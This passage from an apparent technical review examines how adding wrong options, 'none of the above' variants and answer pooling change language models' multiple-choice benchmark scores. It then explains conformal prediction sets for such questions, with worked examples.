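All four results lie between the curves. On MIMIC lists extended to 640 options, GPT-5.4 scored 49.0%, Qwen3-30B scored about 9%, and the two smaller models scored at or near zero. Asking models to reason step by step or criticize their own answers sometimes raised accuracy, but accuracy still fell steeply as the lists grew.

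To find out why, Lin and colleagues measured the log probability that a model gave to each option's number, then subtracted the highest wrong option's score from the correct option's. This gap shrank as lists grew. On HotpotQA, as the number of options rose from 5 to 160, the average gap per token fell from 1.97 to 0.80 for Qwen3-30B, from 0.57 to −0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.75 to −0.45 for Phi-4-mini. A negative gap means that the best wrong option outscored the correct one on average.

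In Llama-3.1-8B, the correct option's score fell sharply while the distractors' scores stayed fairly stable. The researchers conclude that models lose confidence in the right answer and that the distractors aren't getting stronger. This is only partly convincing, because the options compete for a limited total of probability. If the new options had taken an equal share from each existing one, every score would have dropped together and the gap would have stayed the same. A distractor that keeps its score while the total is spread over 160 options has become stronger relative to the others. When the researchers measured probabilities directly, the strongest distractor's probability rose, which supports this objection. As the correct option's probability falls, prediction sets may also need more options to keep including it.

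The models also chose early options too often, and this bias grew with the length of the list. On MIMIC with 160 options, Llama-3.1-8B chose from the first fifth of the list 81% of the time and Qwen3-30B 46%, although the correct answers were spread evenly. The bias remained when the researchers reversed the numbering so that the first option had the highest number. It therefore depends on an option's position in the list, not its number.

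The researchers then kept the wrong options fixed and moved only the correct answer. As the correct answer moved later in the list, Llama-3.1-8B chose it less often and more often stayed with the wrong option it had favored before the correct answer was added. Attention, a model's internal weighting of different parts of the text, didn't explain this, since Phi-4-mini gave more attention to the later options and still chose the early ones.

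Longer prompts alone didn't reproduce the fall. Lin and colleagues added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text without changing the number of options. On HotpotQA, average accuracy rose by 6.4 points for Phi-4-mini and 1.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B, and fell by 0.4 points for Qwen3-30B. On MIMIC, it fell by an average of 2.5 to 6.5 points, whereas Phi-4-mini's accuracy there dropped from 85.0% to 9.0% when the number of options rose from 5 to 160. This control is limited because the padding was one short passage, repeated and labelled as irrelevant to the question, which is much easier to ignore than 159 plausible wrong options. Another comparison partly answers this objection. On MIMIC with 160 options, long distractors made the prompts about 50% longer than short ones did, but didn't consistently lower accuracy further.

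Two changes to the procedure recovered much of the lost accuracy. In staged comparison, the model picks a winner from each small group of options, then repeats this with the winners until one is left. In reshuffled comparison, it answers several times with the list in different orders, then chooses among its answers. Each raised accuracy by about 20 points at 160 options on both HotpotQA and MIMIC.

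| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA, 160 options | Accuracy | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through the full list | 57.5% | 1 |
| Reshuffled comparison | 76.5% | 5.8 |
| Staged comparison | 71.0% | 42 |

These gains suggest that the model could often tell the right answer from the wrong ones but failed to do so in one long list. A low benchmark score on 160 options would then partly reflect difficulty with long lists rather than a lack of knowledge. The size of the gain is uncertain, though. When Lin and colleagues repeated the reshuffled method with five random seeds, they got an average of 54.4% for the same model, task and list length, which would be no improvement, and they don't explain the discrepancy. Staged comparison can also fail because a correct option that loses in an early group can't come back.

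### From one distractor to four

Few benchmarks have 160 options, so smaller changes matter more in practice. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, tested 17 models on three sets of medical questions. They started with the correct answer and one distractor, then added the question's other original distractors one at a time. This avoids the risk that newly written options are faulty. These are the average results for MedQA:

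| Options | Mean accuracy | Only guesses lost | Equal competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| 3 | 67.5% | 68.8% | 62.1% |
| 4 | 62.0% | 64.9% | 52.2% |
| 5 | 57.4% | 62.6% | 45.0% |

Average accuracy on MedQA fell by 19 points as wrong options were added, but 14 of those points came from the lower chance of guessing correctly. Chance-normalised accuracy fell only from .53 to .47. Most of the decline is therefore not evidence for Guo and colleagues' description of models as increasingly lost as options are added.

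The same correction changes the finding that larger models cope better with extra distractors. When a second distractor was added, accuracy fell by 14.4 points for Qwen-2.5 1.5B and 7.1 points for Qwen-2.5 72B. The smaller model guesses more, so it had more lucky guesses to lose. Losing lucky guesses would account for 11.2 and 4.0 points of these falls. That leaves about 3 points unexplained for each model, so by this measure the larger model was hardly more resistant to the added distractor.

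Accuracy fell more on harder questions. On clinical cases from the medical journal *JAMA*, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 90.0% with two options to 78.5% with four. It would have fallen to 85.0% if the added options only made lucky guesses less likely, and to 75.0% if each added option drew as many answers as the original wrong one. GPT-5.2 answered only 400 questions from each set, so each score has a margin of error of several points.

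Adding distractors lowered accuracy more when the right answer was missing. Guo and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the Above", which then became the right choice. On the *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.2 chose it 83.8% of the time with one distractor and 50.7% with three. Averaged over all 17 models, the rate fell from 55.8% to 26.0%, about what random choice would give. To answer correctly, a model has to reject every other option, so each added distractor is another chance to accept a wrong answer.

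### When more options make no difference

Some results show no fall in accuracy. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted...*, turned 300 GSM8K mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions with 5 or 11 options. The last option was always "Something else". Some wrong numbers were 5% or 20% away from the right answer, and others came from combining the problem's numbers at random. The models, run in late 2024, wrote out their reasoning before choosing. The table covers the version in which "Something else" was never correct.

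| Model | 5 options | 11 options | Only guesses lost | Equal competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 91.7% | 90.1% | 80.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83.7% | 71.7% | 81.4% | 67.2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 77.3% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 57.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 67.3% | 45.7% | 62.9% | 45.2% |

GPT-4o's scores with 5 and 11 options did not differ significantly, whichever positions the correct answers were in. With 300 questions, the test was too small to detect the one-point fall expected if added options only make lucky guesses rarer, but large enough to detect the ten-point fall expected if each added option is as tempting as the original wrong ones. Llama-3 8B's accuracy fell by almost exactly the amount expected from fewer lucky guesses, while Gemma 7B's fell almost exactly as expected if the added options were equally tempting.

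This is probably because a model that works out the answer first only has to find that number in the list, so six more numbers make little difference. Gemma 7B often got the calculation wrong and then had to choose among numbers that all looked plausible. GPT-4o's advantage also depended on the task. On 300 logic puzzles about where people or things are, all five models in the experiment showed significant differences, mostly with higher accuracy on 5 options, and GPT-4o lost 3 to 8 points.

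Removing wrong options that a model never picks changes its accuracy little. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning based on fables, cut its options from eight to five by removing distractors that the model had never chosen. GPT-4o's score went from 71.7% to 73.1%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 63.1% to 63.9%. Choosing the distractors this way almost guaranteed a small change, but the result shows that the number of options in a question can be much larger than the number a model is likely to choose.

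### Newer models

The strongest recent models still lose accuracy, by amounts that depend on where the new options come from. Eltahir and colleagues pooled the options of five questions from GPQA, so that each question had 20 candidate answers instead of 4. Gemini 3.8 Flash, answering without extended reasoning, fell from 88.7% to 81.2%. It would have fallen to 85.7% if the added options had only made lucky guesses rarer (lost guesses), and to 55.3% if each had been as tempting as the original wrong options (equal competition). The much weaker Qwen2.5-7B fell from 31.6% to 23.4%, well above the 13.4% expected from lost guesses alone. It probably didn't have to guess among all 20 options, because many obviously answered a different question.

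GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on Turkish exam questions fell further than both curves predict. Bayram (2026), in *Turkish MMLU Pro*, tested it on 981 questions with their original five options, then again with five more options borrowed from other questions in the same subject. At the low reasoning setting, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 83.1%, whereas the predicted accuracy is 92.9% under lost guesses and 86.8% under equal competition. Bayram also shuffled the ten options, but the new order can't explain most of the change, because the model chose a borrowed option on 102 of the 115 questions it newly got wrong. Some of those borrowed options were arguably correct too, so part of the fall is due to flaws in the altered test.

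### What MMLU-Pro changed besides the options

MMLU-Pro is the best-known benchmark with ten options, and in 2024 models scored 16% to 33% lower on it than on MMLU. It would be a mistake to credit that difference to the extra options, because Wang and colleagues changed the questions as well. They built the test in four steps:

1. They ran eight small open models on 13,937 MMLU questions and removed the 5,886 that more than four of the models answered correctly.
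2. They added new questions from a website of science and engineering problems and from two existing sets of university-level problems. About 43% of the final test came from these sources.
3. They had GPT-4 Turbo write six more wrong options per question, which raised the number from four to ten.
4. Experts reviewed the questions and removed faulty options, which is why some questions have fewer than ten.

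The first step, removing easy questions, would by itself have lowered every model's score. GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU when it reasoned step by step. If it had answered all the removed questions correctly, it would have scored about 80% on the rest, even with the same options. Its actual score on MMLU-Pro was 72.6%. The filtering affected Gemma-7B even more, since it was one of the eight models used to decide which questions were too easy. Its score fell from 62.4% to 33.7%.

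Wang and colleagues report other improvements over MMLU. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo widened from about 2 points on MMLU to 9 on MMLU-Pro, and scores typically varied by about 2 points across 24 prompts, compared with 4 to 5 on MMLU. Longer option lists may have helped here too, but so may the harder questions, many of which need calculation. Reasoning step by step raised GPT-4o's score by 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro and by only 1.5 on MMLU.

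To separate these effects, an evaluator has to change the number of options on the same questions. *MMMU-Pro* (2024), a benchmark of questions that combine text with images, reports the step from four options to ten separately from its other changes. Accuracy dropped significantly for every model at that step, which the paper attributes to models having fewer chances to guess correctly. But equal competition would also lower accuracy, so distinguishing the two explanations requires comparing the size of the drop with the drop expected from lost guesses.

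## What makes an added option a fair and effective distractor?

A longer list of options can make a test easier. When Eltahir and colleagues filled their answer pools with the correct answers to unrelated questions, seven models' average accuracy on image questions from MMMU-Pro rose from 39.5% with ten options to 79.8% with 30, because the models could easily rule out most of the options.

The kind of distractor can matter more than the number. Suppose that in the silver question the model gives silver a probability of .50, copper .32, gold .12 and aluminium .06, and that any new option draws probability from the others in proportion. Adding ten options, each with a weight of .01 on the same scale, lowers silver to .50/1.10 = .45, still well ahead of copper at .29. Adding one option with a weight of .60 lowers silver to .50/1.60 = .31 and gives the new option .38, so the model picks the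 new option.

### Where wrong options come from

Evaluators get new distractors in four main ways. These invented examples for the silver question show what each can produce:

| Source | Added option | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random from another question | photosynthesis | Anyone can rule it out without knowing physics |
| Written by a person | gold | Tempts people who know that good connectors are gold-plated |
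| Written by a model | Ag | This is the symbol for silver, so the question now has two correct answers |
| Chosen because models pick it | copper | Tempts models that link copper with electrical wiring |

Options borrowed from other questions are harder to dismiss when the questions are more closely related. On the reading test RACE, five models averaged 89.1% with ordinary multiple choice. When Eltahir and colleagues pooled the options of several questions, average accuracy fell to 77.5% if the questions came from different passages and 71.6% if they shared one. But closely related options are also more likely to be correct by accident, as some were in the Turkish exam test.

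Human-written distractors can also be poor. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) estimated that 11% of questions from student exams had implausible distractors, compared with 56% of questions from other sources, mostly crowd workers.

Even a plausible set of options can give the answer away. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2026) tested whether the correct option is the one people write about most. The study retrieved the five Wikipedia passages closest in meaning to a question's options, without using the question itself, and assigned each passage to the option it most resembled. On four-option questions with the original distractors, always picking the option with the most passages gave 27% to 34% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. When Qwen3 models wrote new distractors for a set of school science questions,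 the same rule reached 38% to 39%, but with distractors by Gemma 4 31B or GPT-OSS-120B it scored about 20%. So knowing that a model wrote the distractors isn't enough to predict their quality. The study doesn't show that language models use this cue.

The remaining approach is to choose distractors by how often models pick them. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) defined a distractor's strength as the share of a model's wrong answers that it accounts for. They cut MMLU-Pro questions to two options, trained models on them by rewarding correct answers, and tested the models on ten-option questions. Training with the strongest distractor instead of the weakest raised accuracy by 3.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 7.1 points for Qwen2-7B. Training on ten options instead of two with a randomly chosen distractor raised it by 6.2 and 3.4 points. The choice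 of distractor therefore mattered more than the number of options for Qwen2-7B, but less for Llama-3.1-8B.

This evidence is about training and may not carry over to test scores, but it does show that a distractor's strength depends on the model. The strongest distractors for DeepSeek-V3.1 worked slightly worse than random ones for both smaller models. An evaluator who keeps the options that one model picks will therefore build a test that is unfairly hard for that model.

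### Flaws that move scores

Balepur and colleagues built BenchMarker to find faulty questions automatically. It uses language models as judges to detect three flaws:

- **Contamination:** the question appears online word for word or nearly so, which means that models may have seen it in training.
- **Shortcuts:** models pick the right answer from the options alone, and the question they infer from those options doesn't match the real one.
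- **Writing errors:** the question breaks rules from a 19-item rubric that educators use. The rules require plausible distractors and a single correct answer, for example, and discourage "none of the above".

Models can answer a question correctly without seeing it and without using a shortcut. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, models answered 83% of questions correctly without seeing them, but in most cases they had worked out what the question must be. Only 6% of the questions counted as having a shortcut. Even the best judges agreed with human labels only about 82% of the time on shortcuts and writing errors and 71% on contamination.

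Balepur and colleagues ran the tool on up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks, then compared ten models' accuracy on questions with and without each flaw.

| Flaw | Accuracy with the flaw | Accuracy without it | Effect on rankings of removing flawed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 81% | 76% | None |
| Shortcuts | 77% | 77% | None |
| Two or more writing errors | 75% | 83% | Shifts of up to two places |

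Removing questions with two or more writing errors moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Removing the same number of questions at random changed the order less. The eight-point gap in accuracy is weaker evidence because it compares different questions, and the badly written ones may also be harder for other reasons. Separating the two effects would require repairing those questions and asking them again.

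### Why a lower score doesn't prove a better test

Earlier attempts to repair benchmarks fixed some flaws and added others. GoldenSwag, a cleaned version of HellaSwag, cut the share of questions with several correct answers from 18% to 4% but raised the share with grammatical mismatches between question and options from 68% to 79%. The ten models' average accuracy fell from 79% on MMLU to 63% on MMLU-Pro. Balepur and colleagues attribute the drop to MMLU-Pro's model-written distractors, although its designers also removed easy questions and added new ones. The judges flagged implausible distractors in 17% of MMLU-Pro questions, up from 7% in MMLU, and more than one correct answer in 22%, up from 10%.

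One MMLU-Pro question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The marked answer is "zero", but one of the added distractors is "does not change", so models that know the answer have to guess which wording is marked correct.

If 22% of the questions had one extra correct option, a model that knew every answer but guessed between the two correct options would score 89%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than that on MMLU-Pro, so either the judges flagged too many questions or strong models can often tell which correct option the answer key lists, perhaps because they have seen the questions before.

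A lower score can come from a better test or a worse one. In a hypothetical example, a strong model knows 90% of the answers, a weak one knows 50%, and both guess on the rest.

| Version of the test | Strong model | Weak model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 92.5% | 62.5% | 30 points |
| Plus a distractor that catches every guess | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Plus a second correct option, marked wrong | 47% | 35% | 12 points |

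Both changes lower the scores, the second much more, but only the first makes it easier to tell the models apart. An evaluator judging a harder test has to check which models lost accuracy and on which options.

Some researchers assume that adding options makes a question harder. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, built MMLU-Robust by adding 5 or 10 plausible distractors to MMLU-Pro's ten options while leaving the questions unchanged. They used it to study a model's last hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes the next token. As options were added, a small share of those numbers carried more of the total activation, which the researchers interpret as a sign of difficulty. But they found the same pattern with longer texts, and adding options also lengthens the prompt, so the measure can't show whether the added distractors were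 good ones.

A second defensible option is especially damaging because models seem to choose the best option without firmly rejecting the others. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) collected MMLU questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options, then asked it about each option separately. GPT-4o accepted 95% of the correct options as true, but also 27% of the wrong ones. Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the correct options and 58% of the wrong ones. Such a model can still score perfectly as long as the correct option looks best to it. But if a distractor is partly right, small differences in wording can decide the answer.

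The researchers also replaced the wrong option that a model had chosen with meaningless symbols, and 31% to 58% of its errors became correct answers. They attribute this to the misleading option, but a model guessing among the three remaining options would get about 33% right, so the lower end of the range is no better than chance.

### "None of the above"

An evaluator can avoid writing distractors by offering "None of the above". Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *WiCkeD*, replaced one randomly chosen option in each question with that phrase. The new option is correct when it replaces the right answer, which happens a quarter of the time on four-option questions. A model that never picked it would lose about a quarter of its correct answers.

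The method fails on questions that ask for the best of several acceptable answers. If it removes the best one, the second-best becomes the right choice, but the answer key wrongly marks "None of the above" as correct. Elhady and colleagues trained a classifier to find these questions, about 20% of MMLU, and left them unchanged.

Average accuracy across 18 open models fell from 70.8% to 58.5%. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 74.7% to 54.9%, losing 26% of its correct answers, about as many as it would lose by never choosing the new option. It went from two points behind Llama-3.1-70B to 12 behind. Step-by-step reasoning hardly changed the average loss on MMLU and two of its successors (5.2 points with reasoning, 5.6 without), though some instruction-tuned models lost less than 2 points when they reasoned.

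Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, went further and replaced the correct answer in every question with "None of the other answers", which was therefore always right. Models lost an average of 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU, and average accuracy fell from about 66% to 30%.

| Model | Original MMLU | Correct answer replaced | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
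| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% |

The researchers argue that the change separates reasoning from memorization, because a model can't link the new answer to anything it has read about the question. They found a smaller loss, 50%, on a private set of Spanish university entrance questions that models are unlikely to have seen. That fits their explanation, but the two sets also differ in subject and difficulty.

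If memorization caused the loss, models should lose more on questions in their original language than on translations, but they lost slightly more on the translations. On MMLU, which was written in English, the loss was 56.9% in English and 58.4% in Spanish. On the entrance questions, which were written in Spanish, it was 49.8% in Spanish and 50.2% in English.

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9%, well below the 25% expected from chance, so it was avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have learned that such options are rarely correct. This test-taking habit can lower a score whether or not the model knows the subject. In this design, "none" is also the correct answer to every question, so a model that always chose it would score 100%.

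Results from questions that the models always answered correctly support the same conclusion. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues replaced the correct option in those questions with "None of the above", GPT-4o chose it 60% of the time and Llama 3 70B 23%. These designs therefore measure whether a model can reject every wrong option, which is a different skill from choosing the right one. That skill does draw on knowledge, since a model that calculates 76 and finds only 75, 22 and 23 has good reason to choose "none". It also matters in practice, because people often ask questions with no good answer among the choices they suggest. But a fall in accuracy on such a test is weak evidence that the model didn't know the original answers.

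How the escape option is presented also affects the result. Eltahir and colleagues deleted the correct answers to two of every five questions about a passage and told the models to write "none" where an answer was missing. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were both about 75% accurate on the remaining questions, but they answered 28% and 70% of the unanswerable ones, respectively. When "none of these" appeared as an option in ordinary multiple-choice questions, those rates fell to 12% and 24%, but both models also declined more of the answerable questions.

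### Reusing the distractors a benchmark already has

Answer pooling, which Eltahir and colleagues used in their tests, makes a saturated benchmark harder without new questions or options. When N questions share a list of M options and the model may use each option only once, the probability of guessing the whole group correctly is (M − N)!/M!. For five four-option questions, pooling lowers this probability from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1.9 million.

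Eltahir and colleagues call the difference between ordinary and pooled accuracy the "elimination credit". On the reading test QuALITY, it was 3 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 24 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Because the credit varied by model, pooling changed some rankings. GPT-OSS-120B scored higher than Gemma 3 12B on ordinary questions (76.6% to 73.1%) but lower after pooling (56.2% to 58.3%).

Some of the errors may come from faulty items, because an option written for one question can also answer another. Three screening models flagged 7.5% of the QuALITY questions for this reason. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered every question in a group correctly 56.2% of the time when the group had no flagged questions, compared with 52.0% across all groups.

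Eltahir and colleagues propose using larger groups of questions as models improve. When they raised the group size from 3 to 6, the share of groups that Qwen3-32B got entirely right fell from 34.8% to 9.0%, but its accuracy per question fell only from 69.5% to 63.9%. Most of the drop in the all-correct score comes from requiring more correct answers per group, rather than from the questions becoming harder. At those accuracies, independent answers would all be right in 34% of groups of three and 7% of groups of six.

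### What a wrong choice reveals

Accuracy treats every wrong answer alike, but a model that picks copper probably knows more about conductivity than one that picks aluminium. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, measured how much this adds, using the answers of 189 models to 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. They adapted the nominal response model, a method from human testing that gives the probability of choosing option k as

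P(k | θ) = exp(aₖθ + cₖ) / Σ exp(aⱼθ + cⱼ)

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, cₖ is the option's basic attraction, and the slope aₖ is how fast that attraction changes with ability. Fei and colleagues added terms for each model's confidence, its preference for certain positions, and its guessing habits on hard questions.

Fisher information measures how precisely an answer lets us estimate ability. In the nominal response model, it equals the probability-weighted variance of the options' slopes. Suppose silver, copper, gold and aluminium have slopes of 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, with probabilities .50, .32, .12 and .06. The full answer provides .378 units of information. Knowing only whether the answer was right provides .212, so knowing which wrong option was chosen adds .167, or 79%.

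In the real data, it added 101% on average, with a gain on every benchmark. If the statistical model describes the answers correctly, evaluators could estimate ability as precisely with about half as many questions. Fei and colleagues also estimated the ability of held-out models using only the questions each one got wrong. The resulting ranking had a correlation of .943 with the ranking from all the data, compared with .979 for a ranking based only on right-or-wrong marks.

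The researchers call a distractor informative if it is the most likely choice at some level of ability. Newer benchmarks tend to have more of these, and many have more than one per question. This definition is a better test of an added option than how much the option lowers accuracy. A good distractor attracts weaker models and becomes less attractive as ability rises. An option that keeps attracting the strongest models, with a slope close to the correct answer's, may well be a second correct answer, as "does not change" was when the listed answer was "zero".

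Estimating these slopes requires option probabilities from many models of different ability. The 189 models answered without reasoning first, so distractors that worked on them may not work on models that reason first.

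## What is coverage, and how is a prediction set built?

A prediction set keeps every plausible option, such as both copper and silver, so it needs a cutoff for how probable an option must be to count as plausible. Adding options until their probabilities total 90% would work if the probabilities were accurate, but language models' probabilities often aren't.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can attach such sets to any model. The evaluator picks a target coverage, such as 90%, gives the model questions with known answers, and looks for the cut-off that keeps the correct answer often enough to meet that target. The most widely used form, split conformal prediction, dates from 2002, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024). It doesn't require retraining the model or assuming that the model is accurate, but a poor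 model gets larger sets.

### Building a set step by step

The evaluator starts with an error rate α, which is 0.1 for a coverage target of 90%, and a calibration set of n questions with known answers.

1. Choose a score that is high when an option looks wrong to the model. The simplest is 1 minus the option's probability.
2. Compute the score of the correct answer to each calibration question, and sort these n scores from smallest to largest.
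3. Take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. For each new question, keep every option that scores at or below the threshold.

Suppose that the correct answers to nine calibration questions have scores of .05, .10, .15, .20, .30, .40, .55, .70 and .90, so the model gave them probabilities from .95 down to .10. With α = .2, the rule picks the score in position 10 × .8 = 8, which is .70. An option stays in the set if its score is at most .70, meaning that its probability is at least .30. The three versions of the silver question then come out like this:

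| Version | Most probable options | Prediction set | Top answer | Silver in the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | silver .50, copper .32 | silver, copper | right | yes |
| Reworded stem | copper .42, silver .36 | silver, copper | wrong | yes |
| Six distractors added | silver .28, copper .22 | empty | right | no |

Rewording the question changes the model's answer but not the prediction set. When wrong options are added, the model still answers correctly, but no option reaches the threshold of .30, so the set is empty. That threshold came from four-option questions, so an evaluator who wants sets for ten-option questions should calibrate on ten-option questions.

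A higher target makes the sets larger. At 90%, the threshold is the ninth smallest score, .90, so any option with a probability of at least .10 stays, and gold joins silver and copper in both four-option versions. At 95%, the threshold would be the tenth smallest of nine scores, which doesn't exist, so the set must include every option to guarantee coverage. The minimum number of calibration questions is nine for a 90% target, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

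*Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports an early application of conformal prediction to a large language model, Meta's LLaMA-13B, on 16 MMLU subjects. For each question, the researchers averaged the probabilities of the four answer letters over ten prompts, each with a different solved example. They calibrated on a random half of each subject's questions and tested on the other half, with a target coverage of 90%. The prediction sets were largest in subjects that were hard for the model, such as formal logic and college chemistry.

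### Why the correct answer is in the set often enough

To prove that coverage meets the target, suppose we draw ten questions and pick one at random as the new one, leaving nine for calibration. The score of the new question's correct answer is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, from smallest to largest. It is at or below the threshold, the eighth smallest of the nine calibration scores, exactly when it ranks among the lowest eight of all ten, which happens 8 times in 10. Step 4 puts the correct answer in the set whenever its score is at or below the threshold, so coverage is 80%, the target for α = .2.

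In general, the chance that a new score falls at or below the k-th smallest of n calibration scores is k/(n + 1), as Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, sets out. Putting in k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ gives

1 − α ≤ P(correct answer in the set) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The upper limit holds only if no two scores are tied. Without both the n + 1 and the rounding up, coverage can fall below the target. With ten calibration questions and a target of 80%, taking the eighth smallest score would give a coverage of only 8/11, or 73%. Under the rule, 11 × .8 = 8.8 rounds up to 9, and the ninth smallest score gives 9/11, or 82%.

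The argument needs exchangeability only for the step that treats every rank as equally likely. A sequence of questions is exchangeable if shuffling it leaves its joint distribution unchanged. This is a weaker condition than independence. Questions drawn without replacement from a fixed benchmark aren't independent, because each draw changes what remains, but they are exchangeable. Splitting a benchmark at random into calibration and test questions therefore meets the condition.

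Calibrating on one kind of question and testing on another breaks the coverage guarantee. When Kumar and colleagues calibrated on high-school computer science and tested on business ethics, coverage was about 83% instead of 90%. A random split can also mislead if the model has memorized the benchmark. Coverage on the test half will be fine because the questions in both halves are equally familiar, but the threshold will probably be too strict for questions the model has never seen.

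The proof does not require the probabilities to be accurate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that even random noise would work as a score. The sets would then be random collections of options, just large enough to reach the target coverage.

The guarantee is also an average over questions. If 90% of a benchmark's questions are easy and 10% are hard, sets that always contain the answer to the easy ones and never the answer to the hard ones have a coverage of 90%. Statisticians call this average version marginal coverage. Conditional coverage, which would require 90% for each question, is impossible to guarantee without strong assumptions about the data. An evaluator can come closer to conditional coverage by computing a separate threshold for each known group of questions, such as each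 MMLU subject, but each group then needs enough calibration questions.

### Two ways to score an option

The score in the nine-question example, 1 minus the option's probability, is called LAC, for "least ambiguous set-valued classifier". It comes from *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016), which proves that if the probabilities are correct, keeping every option whose probability is above a single cut-off gives the smallest average set size for a given coverage.

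*Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) criticises LAC for applying the same cut-off whether one option has nearly all the probability or the options are almost level. With a cut-off of .30, a model that gives each of four options a probability of .25 gets an empty set on the question where it is least certain. LAC therefore tends to include the correct answer too often on easy questions and too rarely on hard ones.

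Their alternative, adaptive prediction sets or APS, adds up probabilities from the most probable option down to the one it is scoring:

APS score of option y = sum of p(y′) over all options y′ with p(y′) ≥ p(y)

| Option, original wording | Probability | LAC score | APS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | .50 | .50 | .50 |
| Copper | .32 | .68 | .82 |
| Gold | .12 | .88 | .94 |
| Aluminium | .06 | .94 | 1.00 |

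APS needs its own threshold because the same nine calibration questions have different scores under APS than under LAC. Suppose the correct answer was the model's first choice on seven questions, its second on one and its third on another. The APS scores could then be .45, .60, .70, .80, .82, .85, .90, .95 and .97. The threshold is the eighth score, .95, so the set for the silver question is silver, copper and gold, one more option than under LAC.

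The larger set is partly a side effect of how this version of APS treats confident answers. A correct answer with a probability of .95 has the lowest LAC score in the list, .05, but one of the highest APS scores, .95. A model that is often confident and right therefore pushes its own APS threshold towards 1, and nearly every option gets in. The original method avoids this with a random number. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) gives it in compact form:

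randomised APS score = (sum of p(y′) over options with p(y′) > p(y)) + u × p(y)

Here u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The confident correct answer now scores anywhere from 0 to .95, so it no longer raises the threshold. The drawback is that the same question can get a different set on another run.

Many evaluations leave u out, which can make prediction sets larger than they need to be. Xin and colleagues used APS on the raw probabilities of Qwen3-8B with a target of 90%. Coverage on five benchmarks was between 98.9% and 100%, and the sets held more than 5.5 of the six options on average. With 3,000 calibration questions and no ties, expected coverage can't exceed the target by more than 1/3,001, so the excess probably came from tied scores or from a variant of APS that always adds one more option.

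*Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) reports that APS covered hard images too often and easy ones too rarely, the opposite of LAC's bias. When APS returned sets of more than 100 image categories, they contained the right one 97% of the time, against a target of 90%.

LAC can produce empty sets. They tend to appear when the coverage target is low or the model is usually confident, because the cut-off that keeps enough correct answers can then be higher than every option's probability on an uncertain question. Sadinle and colleagues offer two fixes. The first puts the model's top answer into every empty set, which would give the ten-option silver question the set {silver}. The second lowers the cut-offs gradually until no set is empty, choosing each step so that the average set grows as little as possible. The first is simpler, but it leaves the model's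 most doubtful questions with a single option, so they look like its most certain ones.

### Coverage rate and set size

Two numbers summarize the result on N test questions, where Cᵢ is the prediction set for question i and cᵢ its correct answer:

coverage rate = (number of questions with cᵢ in Cᵢ) / N

set size = (|C₁| + |C₂| + … + |C_N|) / N

Suppose ten test questions produce six sets with one option, three with two and one with four, and nine of the ten sets contain the correct answer. The coverage rate is 90% and the average set size is (6 + 6 + 4)/10 = 1.6.

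Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, proposed comparing language models by set size as well as accuracy, and using the coverage rate to check that the procedure worked. The coverage rate can serve only as a check, because a procedure that ignored the questions would reach 90% coverage if it returned all four options nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time.

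If a model's probabilities carry no information about the answer, this procedure keeps each option with a probability of about 1 − α, so the average set holds about (1 − α) × K of the K options. At a 90% target, this is 3.6 of four options, 5.4 of six or 9 of ten. Set sizes from tests with different numbers of options can't be compared without accounting for this baseline, just as raw accuracies can't be compared without accounting for chance.

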